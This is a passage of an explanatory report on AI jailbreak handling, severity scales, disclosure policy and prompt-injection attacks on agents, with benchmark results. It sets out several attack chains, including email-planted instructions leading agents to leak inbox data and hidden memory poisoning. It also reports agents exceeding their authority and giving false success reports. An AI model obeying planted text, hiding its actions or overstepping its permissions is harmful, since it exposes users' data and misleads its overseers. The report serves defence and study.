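2. A language model drafts a report on each high-ranking attack, and an analyst checks it.
3. The analyst writes a signature, a rule that matches text typical of the attack.
4. The team tests the signature on a store of earlier prompts to see whether it would block legitimate ones, and then releases it.
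5. Software applies the new technique to many harmful requests, which produces training examples for a classifier.
6. The retrained classifier first runs in shadow, without blocking anything, and the team can return to the previous version if something goes wrong.

The priority score is P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E)/3, where T is the priority of the attack technique, M is the priority of the affected models, S is the credibility of the source, and E is how easy the attack is to carry out. If each is scored from 0 to 5, an attack gets about 3.8 when its technique is dangerous (5), it affects popular models (4), it comes from an unreviewed paper (2), and it is trivial to copy (5). M and E get half weight because the team considers the technique itself the best guide to a threat's urgency.

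A signature needs no retraining, so it can go out as soon as it passes its tests, but it only matches wording. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts, and the adapted versions often worked. The signature gives the company time to train its classifier to recognise the method behind the wording. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) proposes a more automatic loop for updating defences, because new attacks appear before people can make the updates by hand.

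Hurried repairs can harm honest customers. Swanda and colleagues warn that a retrained classifier may suddenly block requests it used to allow, so they test it in shadow first. Sometimes the quickest safe repair is to remove the capability temporarily. For example, the shop could send all refunds to staff until its new rule is ready.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. A small number of trusted organisations received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using those abilities.

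Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

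The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The repair therefore took at most 18 days, but the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers would get help with routine security work before anything dangerous. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique got into this margin but not past it.

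Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the flaw being minor. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic is also the source of the claim that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. No developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same rule would stop almost all new releases. The government also has a reasonable case, because three days after release, outsiders couldn't be sure that the technique exposed only minor flaws. If it had given users access to the abilities of Mythos 5, every extra day could have helped criminals break into systems.

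The dispute therefore depends on how quickly someone can determine what a jailbreak makes possible. On the day of the order, Anthropic had already reported that other public models could find the demonstrated vulnerabilities without any bypass. An independent tester with access to the report and those models could have checked that claim before the government decided on a full withdrawal.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

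In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for such cases, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Cyber Jailbreak Severity runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four scores:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
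- *Breadth* is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the flaw.

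Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, because no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, released a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It gives four scores from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*:

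| Factor | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools and models | Abilities similar to the model's without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

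The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Suppose a well-funded team finds a jailbreak that unlocks a model's full ability to find vulnerabilities and write malware, but the jailbreak takes an expert to steer. The scores are 3, 3, 0 and 0, a total of 6 out of 12. If someone posts the method online, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 9, although the model hasn't changed. The framework converts the total to a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how low or high that rating can go. The Forum invited comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then.

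By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique has a capability gain of zero, so it would be rated CJS-0. The rating would be the same even if the technique were easy to find and use. It may well have been, since Anthropic describes it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Such a rating would have been a strong argument against the withdrawal.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that runs a bug bounty for AI models, takes a different approach. Its score depends on reach and on the quality of the answers:

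Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V and M are the shares of vendors and models affected, R is the share of harmful subjects the method works on, and F is how fully the answers meet the request. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95. The formula doesn't measure whether the answers add to what attackers can already do. But unlike capability gain, it does reflect how widely a method works, and a method that works on many companies' models has exposed a weakness that their safeguards share.

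Another drawback of measuring capability gain against existing tools is that the baseline includes other companies' models, so a jailbreak of a well-guarded model can score zero because a poorly guarded competitor already gives the same help. This is the right way to measure how much harm a particular jailbreak adds, but it is misleading as a measure of danger to the public, because if every company's safeguards failed in the same way, each failure could score zero.

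The Fable case suggests recording two things separately about a jailbreak. The additional harm it makes possible now should decide emergency measures such as withdrawing a model. What it reveals about the safeguards, including whether a small variation could enable something worse, should decide how urgently the developer repairs them. The Amazon technique would rate very low on additional harm, but it still deserved the prompt repair it got because it had passed a classifier that was supposed to stop it.

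Both cyber scales are also unsuitable for many deployers. A customer who talks the shop's bot into a refund gains no offensive capability, but the shop loses money. The Forum notes that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful and should be handled under ordinary policies and security ratings. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions. For the shop, that means multiplying the loss per refund by the number an attacker could get before someone noticed.

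Even the word "universal" has no fixed meaning. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on 75% of the requests in one domain, while the bounty on Anthropic's newest classifiers required detailed answers to all eight of its questions. The companies working with Anthropic on the severity framework are also looking for a standard definition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

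### Who should hear about a new jailbreak

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can tell the developer, other companies whose models may be affected, the government or the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that present arrangements keep too much information between the researcher and one developer. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company that the same method works on its model.

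Other companies offer less. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Wider disclosure would help defenders. Cisco's nightly collection depends on researchers publishing what they find, and a jailbreak that works on several companies' models stays dangerous until all of them know about it. Publicity also pressures developers, which otherwise grade the severity of their own failures and benefit from low grades. After the Fable withdrawal, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks that anyone can join without a non-disclosure agreement. It pays nothing, but researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic,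 and they can warn other companies.

The main argument against disclosure is that attackers also read what researchers publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this for powerful jailbreaks that developers haven't fixed. They propose an embargo like those used for software flaws, where researchers wait a few months for a repair before publishing. They would then let researchers describe their work in general terms while keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret.

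That compromise works less well for language models than for ordinary software. A software patch usually closes a specific hole, but a repaired classifier may still miss variations on the same method. FAR.AI built its attacks from general methods, many of them public, so a description without the exact prompt can still help an attacker. Nobody can make people who have downloaded an open-weight model install a repair. These are good reasons to delay publishing even a general description while the method still works elsewhere. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report.

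Those reasons are much weaker when it comes to keeping a jailbreak from other developers or from governments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are jailbreak researchers and would benefit from more credit and better-paid bounties, but their proposal doesn't depend on trusting them. The clearinghouse could also publish how many serious jailbreaks each model has had and how long each repair took, which would let deployers compare suppliers without giving attackers a method.

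## How attacks change when the model is an agent

As the shop's refund bot illustrated, an agent can cause harm even if no one acts on what it writes. An agent also reads far more than its user types, and strangers write much of what it reads.

### The agent loop

An agent repeats four steps until it finishes the task or reaches a limit:

1. The model reads its context, which contains the system prompt, the user's request and everything that has happened so far.
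2. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call names a function and fills in its arguments, such as the address and body of an email.
3. The software around the model runs the function.
4. The software adds the result to the context, and the model reads it on the next turn.

The model only predicts text, and the software around it turns some of that text into tool calls. The result of each call stays in the context, so a hostile passage that the model reads on the third turn can influence every later call.

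ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, shows how this leads to a leak. The security firm Radware made it public in September 2025. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* explains that Deep Research can search the web or a user's inbox and write a report on what it finds. The attacker first sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. The attack then goes through the loop:

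1. The user asks the agent to analyse the day's emails from the HR department.
2. The agent calls its email tool, and the software returns the messages, including the attacker's.
3. The model reads the hidden instructions, which present an extra step as necessary for a complete report.
4. The model calls its browsing tool to open an address on the attacker's server, and the request carries sensitive data from the inbox.
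5. The agent writes its report, and the user sees nothing unusual.

The user had allowed the agent to read mail and open web pages. The attacker changed only which page it opened and what the request contained. Opening a page also sends information to whoever runs the site, because the request can carry data. According to The Decoder, Radware's researchers located the core weakness in the agent's ability to run tools, not in the model. That is only partly right, because a model that ignored the planted instructions would not have leaked anything. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

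### Email, browsing and code

When an agent reads email, anyone who knows the address can send it text. Fortune (2025) reported the first known "zero-click" attack on an agent, which works without the victim clicking anything. The startup Aim Security found the flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. It made the flaw public on 11 June 2025. An attacker could send an email to get sensitive information from the applications and data sources connected to Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

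An agent may be able to send data out even without a tool for sending it. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an email assistant that leaked the contents of dozens of messages, some financial, legal or medical, when its user asked for a summary of recent mail. The assistant could display images from a Google web domain, and an image request to that domain could also submit data to the attacker's form. Superhuman, which makes the assistant, fixed the flaw. A deployer checking how data could leave therefore has to include anything that makes a web request, such as image previews.

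When an agent browses the web, anyone who can publish a page or comment on one can try to attack it. If one page in a thousand contained an injection, an agent that reads 40 pages per task would encounter at least one injection in about 4% of its tasks.

A browser agent works in sessions where the user has already logged in, so a hijacked agent can use the user's accounts without stealing a password. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the security firm Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers and browser assistants: Claude for Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot Edge. Notebookcheck reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough to start an attack. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in the attack on Claude for Chrome, a single request to summarise an inbox led to the attacker copying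 the user's Gmail, gaining access to their Google Drive, and taking over their Slack, X and Claude accounts.

If an agent can run code, an attacker may be able to use anything on the machine that the agent can use, including files, stored credentials and the network. The AI Now Institute built an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that ran unauthorised code on the machine while these coding agents were searching software for vulnerabilities. Agents doing this work are especially exposed because the material they inspect may come from the attacker.

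A flaw in the agent Manus let an email trigger code execution. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs sent hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to Manus. At first the agent warned its user about them. The researchers then disguised a harmless test program in an email, and Manus ran it on its server while trying to decode the message, warning the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty, and the attack no longer works. A monitor that checks an action after it happens can't prevent the first theft, though it can help with the clean-up.

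This kind of access is already common. According to a 2026 Menlo report cited by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email, 33% to their browser and 20% to financial accounts.

### Memory that outlasts the attack

Many personal agents keep notes between conversations about things like their user's preferences and unfinished tasks. An injection that changes those notes can keep affecting the agent after the original email has left the context. An attacker targeting the shop might plant a note saying that a supplier has changed its bank account. The note would have no effect until an employee asked the agent to pay that supplier.

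Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, describe one run of such an agent as

(y, Δs) = A(s, t, x)

where s is the stored memory, t is the task, x is any outside content, y is the reply the user sees, and Δs is the change to memory. During the attack, x includes the planted email and Δs contains the false note. In a later session there may be no outside content at all, but the agent starts from s with Δs added. A filter on incoming content would find nothing in that session, because the attacker's claim is now part of the agent's own notes.

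The researchers tested 56 cases with one planted email each. They assumed that the attacker could not see the victim's agent or try again, so they trained an attacking model in advance against an imitation of one. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply, and later acted on it. The table gives the share of cases in which all three happened:

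| Model running the agent | Scheduled inbox check, no user present | User asks about the inbox | User also asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Asking the agent to report its actions exposed most attacks but prevented far fewer. GPT-5.4 still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 94.6%, so the user would have to notice the entry in the report and delete it. Scheduled checks are more dangerous because no user is present to ask for a report, and some agents send no message unless they find something urgent.

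These rates probably overstate how well the attack would work with an arbitrary false memory. The researchers wrote 200 candidate cases, kept the 108 in which the false memory changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when they inserted it by hand, and drew the 56 test cases from those. But this selection doesn't explain why the agents stored the memories so readily.

One result suggests this attack could become harder to notice as agents improve. An agent running MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98.2% of cases when a user was present, but its replies hid the attack in only 21.4%, because the model tended to print its reasoning where the user could read it. Developers usually treat that as a defect, and fixing it would make the agent more pleasant to use but also remove the text that could alert the user to the attack.

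### Connectors, tool descriptions and other agents

A connector links an agent to an outside service such as Slack or Dropbox. It usually provides several tools, each with a description of what it does and when to use it. The model reads these descriptions as part of its context, so whoever writes them can influence the agent before it opens any email. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) counts a model's tools, as well as its data, among the places where attackers can insert instructions.

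Connectors also change after a company approves them. The security firm PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude, and 931 of them changed within six weeks, according to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days*. Their suppliers added 1,686 tools and rewrote 1,127 descriptions. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24, and the number that could destroy data rose from none to four. If connectors change independently at this rate, a company that uses five has about a 90% chance that at least one will change within six weeks.

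PromptArmor's figures show that product updates like these can make a security review of an agent out of date within weeks, though they aren't evidence that any supplier acted maliciously. Data may also travel further than the review assumed, because about two in five Claude connectors pass requests on to other AI services. For example, a meeting search through the Zoom connector may go to any of ten outside AI providers.

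When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an injected instruction can spread between them. This can happen even when a restricted agent reads the untrusted material and passes only a summary to a more powerful one. The security blogger veganmosfet (2026) tried this setup with the personal agent OpenClaw. The agent that read the email could not run code, open files or use the network, but it could still write to the main agent, and a planted email got the main agent to run code through the summary.

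OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, adds the risk of cascading failures, in which an error spreads through agents that rely on one another's output. If the shop's email agent wrongly records that a supplier has changed its bank account, the purchasing agent and the accounting agent may both accept the record, and a person comparing their reports would find no discrepancy.

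### Four causes of harm

An agent may send private files to a stranger because of an attack or for some other reason, and the right fix depends on the cause.

| Cause | Who is behind it | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | A third party who plants text that the agent reads | The model's resistance to planted text, and the limits on what the agent can do |
| Misuse | The agent's own user | Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring |
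| A software flaw | Anyone who can reach the faulty code | The code |
| Overreach | No attacker | The model's training, and the limits on what the agent can do |

Some incidents have more than one cause. The Superhuman leak required both a planted instruction and a faulty rule about images, so fixing either would have stopped it.

The clearest case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believes was working for the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The group told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

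The people instructing the agent in that campaign were its users, so they did not need to hijack it. They also chose its tools, so the limits that protect the shop from a stranger's email would not have restrained them. The relevant defences are those against jailbreaks, especially monitoring that connects harmless-looking requests across an account's history. Anthropic is the only source for the details, and it also reported that the model's reports of success were sometimes false.

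An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. This is a different problem because there is no hostile text to detect or attacker to shut out.

### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude see web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX found that other extensions could give it commands even without special permissions. The extension accepted messages from any script running on the claude.ai website and, as CyberScoop reported, did not check who was running the script. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks with prompts the company had written.

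That stopped other extensions from supplying their own instructions, but they could still start the nine tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments. The security firm Manifold Security found that the extension starts a task when someone clicks a particular button on claude.ai but never checks whether a person made the click, so another extension that can run a script on that site can fake it (The Hacker News, 2026).

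In the default mode, Claude then shows an approval box that the user has to click before Claude reads anything. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

No improvement to the model would have stopped this attack, because the prompt was Anthropic's own, contained nothing hostile, and reached the model as a request from the user. A model that refused it would also have to refuse honest users who clicked the same button. The flaw was the same whether the extension ran Opus, Sonnet or Fable. The extension is an ordinary confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on an attacker's behalf. Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, but that label suggests the wrong fix, because the attacker never writes any text for the model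 to read.

A user who has installed a malicious extension is already in trouble, but the flaw increases the harm the extension can do. An extension with permission to alter only claude.ai can use the flaw to trigger actions in several of the user's other accounts, such as Gmail, over which it would otherwise have no power.

The approval box protects users, but only if they are suspicious when it appears. OWASP's list includes attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent, such as persuading a user to approve a harmful action because the agent recommends it. Here the box would show a routine task from a familiar product, and some users would approve it without wondering why the box had appeared.

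Unlike prompt injection, this flaw can be fixed without solving an open research problem. Manifold says one line of code could reject forged clicks. It reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 May 2026. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day but closed it because an earlier one already covered the underlying weakness. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July, eight releases later, and found the same code. Anthropic had not released a fix by 14 July, more than seven weeks after Manifold's report.

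### What criminals have tried

Researchers found EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Manus flaw, and carried out the browser and memory attacks. There is less evidence of criminals attacking agents, and most of it shows attempts without confirmed victims.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in an archive of public web pages that grows by two to three billion pages a month. Software first looked for phrases common in known injections, then Google's Gemini model classified each match by intent, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection, so a deployer who blocks every page containing a suspicious phrase would mostly block pages like these.

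Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems leave the site alone. A small number were meant to steal data, and others were meant to make agents delete the files on the user's machine. Google considered these crude and found no sign that criminals were using the advanced methods researchers had published. The 32% rise in malicious injections over three months therefore started from a small number of mostly crude attempts. But the search excluded most social media, could not cover private email, and relied on familiar phrases that a skilled attacker would avoid.

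*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the security firm Zscaler published in July 2026, describes two campaigns with a clearer criminal purpose. One site posed as documentation for a Python library, and text hidden from human visitors told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Another site impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and told agents to treat it as the official site. Both operators also manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their sites.

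Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites using 26 models. Four models paid for the fake licence. Two accepted the false DeBank site as genuine, each under different conditions, but no model did so when it could compare the site with the real one. The agent ran in a test environment with no real money and no spending limit, so Zscaler goes too far in saying that the results demonstrate real-world impact. The cryptocurrency address on the fake documentation site had received payments, but they were larger than the licence fee, so Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier crimes. The campaigns show that criminals want to rob agents, but they don't establish that any agent has paid them.

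The security firm Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Coding agents look for files with this name because developers use them to give standing instructions for a project. The file looked like engineering notes, but it contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which let the holder use accounts that are already logged in. The firm stopped the attack before it did serious damage. It could not establish how the file had arrived, but suspects that a compromised website made the browser download it.

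Forever Security reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. It believes neither company has a bug to patch, because the agents are supposed to follow such files. The danger comes from combining that feature with a folder where websites can save files without asking. Forever Security advises users never to start an agent in the Downloads folder, and to read any unfamiliar instruction file before an agent does. More attempts are likely. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools specifically for agents.

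## How well current agents resist injected instructions

Some agents released in mid-2026 resist injected instructions much better than their predecessors, but their measured resistance still depends heavily on the attacker. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated attacker hijacked its model Claude Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts on coding tasks. In September it reported that a better-trained attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same tasks.

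### The July tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results from four tests. One is a benchmark of fixed attacks that also covers other companies' models. The other three each test Claude in one kind of working environment, or "surface".

The fixed attacks come from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. It replaces the firm's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, on which Claude models scored too close to perfect for it to distinguish one release from the next. Gray Swan built the new benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. In a public contest with 28 scenarios, competitors tried to make agents do something irreversible, such as leak private data, delete files or send money. The benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

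| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than 15 attempts achieved against Opus 5. The Claude models ran without added safeguards, while the others ran on their public services, which may include some. Any effect of this difference would have favoured Anthropic's competitors.

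For coding, Anthropic tested Opus 5 with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 test scenarios against earlier models. Shade also attacked the model on 14 computer-use tasks, in which the agent looks at a screen and clicks. For browsing, professional red-teamers supplied attacks for 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training, and a program checked whether each attack had worked.

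The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were probes that check each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The browsing test used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. All results below use extended reasoning.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
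| Coding | 200 | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% of attempts, 7 of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing | 10 | 31.5% of attempts, 81 of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | No attempts, no scenarios |

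The successful attacks were concentrated in a few scenarios. If all 40 coding scenarios had been equally hard, attackers with a 0.56% success rate per attempt would have broken about 27 of them within 200 attempts, but they broke only 13. In the 11 browsing scenarios that attackers broke, roughly four in ten attempts succeeded. An agent with a low average attack success rate can therefore still have tasks on which an attacker usually wins, and a deployer needs to know whether its task is one of them.

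A model's resistance to injection on one surface is a poor guide to its resistance on another. Opus 5 was not Anthropic's most resistant model on every surface. Attacks on Sonnet 5, a smaller model, succeeded in 0.31% of coding attempts and 0.93% of browsing attempts without safeguards. Mythos 5 came close to Opus 5 on the fixed attacks, but browsing attacks on it succeeded in 29.7% of attempts.

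### Computer use over the year

Computer use had been a weak point early in 2026. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February, resisted every attack in a coding test but gave way to 17.8% of single attempts on computer-use tasks. Later cards give results for the same kind of test, again with extended reasoning on:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts, with safeguards |
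|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 50% (7 of 14) | 57% (8 of 14) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 7% (1 of 14) | 7% (1 of 14) |

This is a large fall, but results from different tests aren't directly comparable. In November 2025 the older Opus 4.5 resisted every computer-use attack with extended reasoning on, so either the next model was much worse or the attacker had improved. The coding results have the same problem, with the attack success rate rising from zero for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for the newer Opus 4.8. The safest comparison is between models that faced the same attacker at the same time, and there Opus 5 clearly improved on Opus 4.8.

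### A stronger attacker in September

Anthropic retested Opus 5 for the system card of Claude Fable 5.1, which it published on 1 September 2026. By then Gray Swan had a new version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It used the same 40 coding scenarios and again had 200 attempts at each. These are the results with extended reasoning on, and the number in brackets is how many of the 40 scenarios fell:

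| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

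Probes blocked about four-fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because the attacker had trained on the test scenarios and could make 200 attempts. That is a fair view for a company whose agent uses tools outsiders can't see, but it is less reassuring for a coding agent that anyone can buy and practise attacking.

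Even the earlier attacker did better against Opus 5 in September than in July, when it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and in 13 scenarios. This is probably because the September tests were the first to include a different safeguard, in which the older Opus 4.8 answers requests to Anthropic's newer models that its cybersecurity classifier flags. In the earlier attacker's coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1.

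A safeguard against misuse had therefore passed many tasks to a model that is easier to hijack. In the stronger attacker's test, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and no attack on them succeeded. All the recorded failures in that test came from Opus 4.8. The classifier had removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so Fable 5.1 alone might not have resisted every attack. The failures still show why a deployer should test the whole system with every safeguard on. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

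The September card also corrects the July one. Gray Swan found that runs labelled as having no extended reasoning had used it. In the corrected computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning on and 3.57% with it off, and the number of broken scenarios rose from one to four. Turning reasoning off to save money may make an agent much less resistant to attacks.

Gray Swan had also enlarged its fixed benchmark, to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% against Opus 5, while Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%. Most of Fable 5.1's failures were in computer use, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero for other tools. Fable 5.1 thus had a 1.0% rate against varied fixed attacks, but a determined attacker succeeded in 38 of 40 coding scenarios. Both results include the model's fallback.

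### Who publishes comparable numbers

Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest thing to a common measure, because the firm runs the same attacks on models from several developers. In the September results, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Models targeted in Gray Swan's contests look worse on the attacks those contests produce, so Anthropic left them out of its September comparison, which makes the comparison fairer but less complete.

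Developers' own tests are harder to compare. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI added injection results to its GPT-5.6 system card, with low failure rates for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. VentureBeat noted in its coverage of the Opus 4.8 card that other developers did not separate their results by surface as Anthropic did. Without that separation, a developer can report a low rate for chat and leave out a high one for browsing. Because Anthropic publishes more detail, the worst published numbers are often its own, but competitors' unpublished results aren't necessarily better.

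A different benchmark, LivePI, ranks the models in a similar order. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists May 2026 attack success rates of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% for Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% for GLM-5 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The listing omits how many attempts the attacker had, so the order is more useful than the rates.

The number of attacks in a benchmark can also be misleading. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. Gray Swan removes duplicates before choosing its attacks, which should help, but differently worded attacks may still use the same trick.

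### Has anyone solved browser injection?

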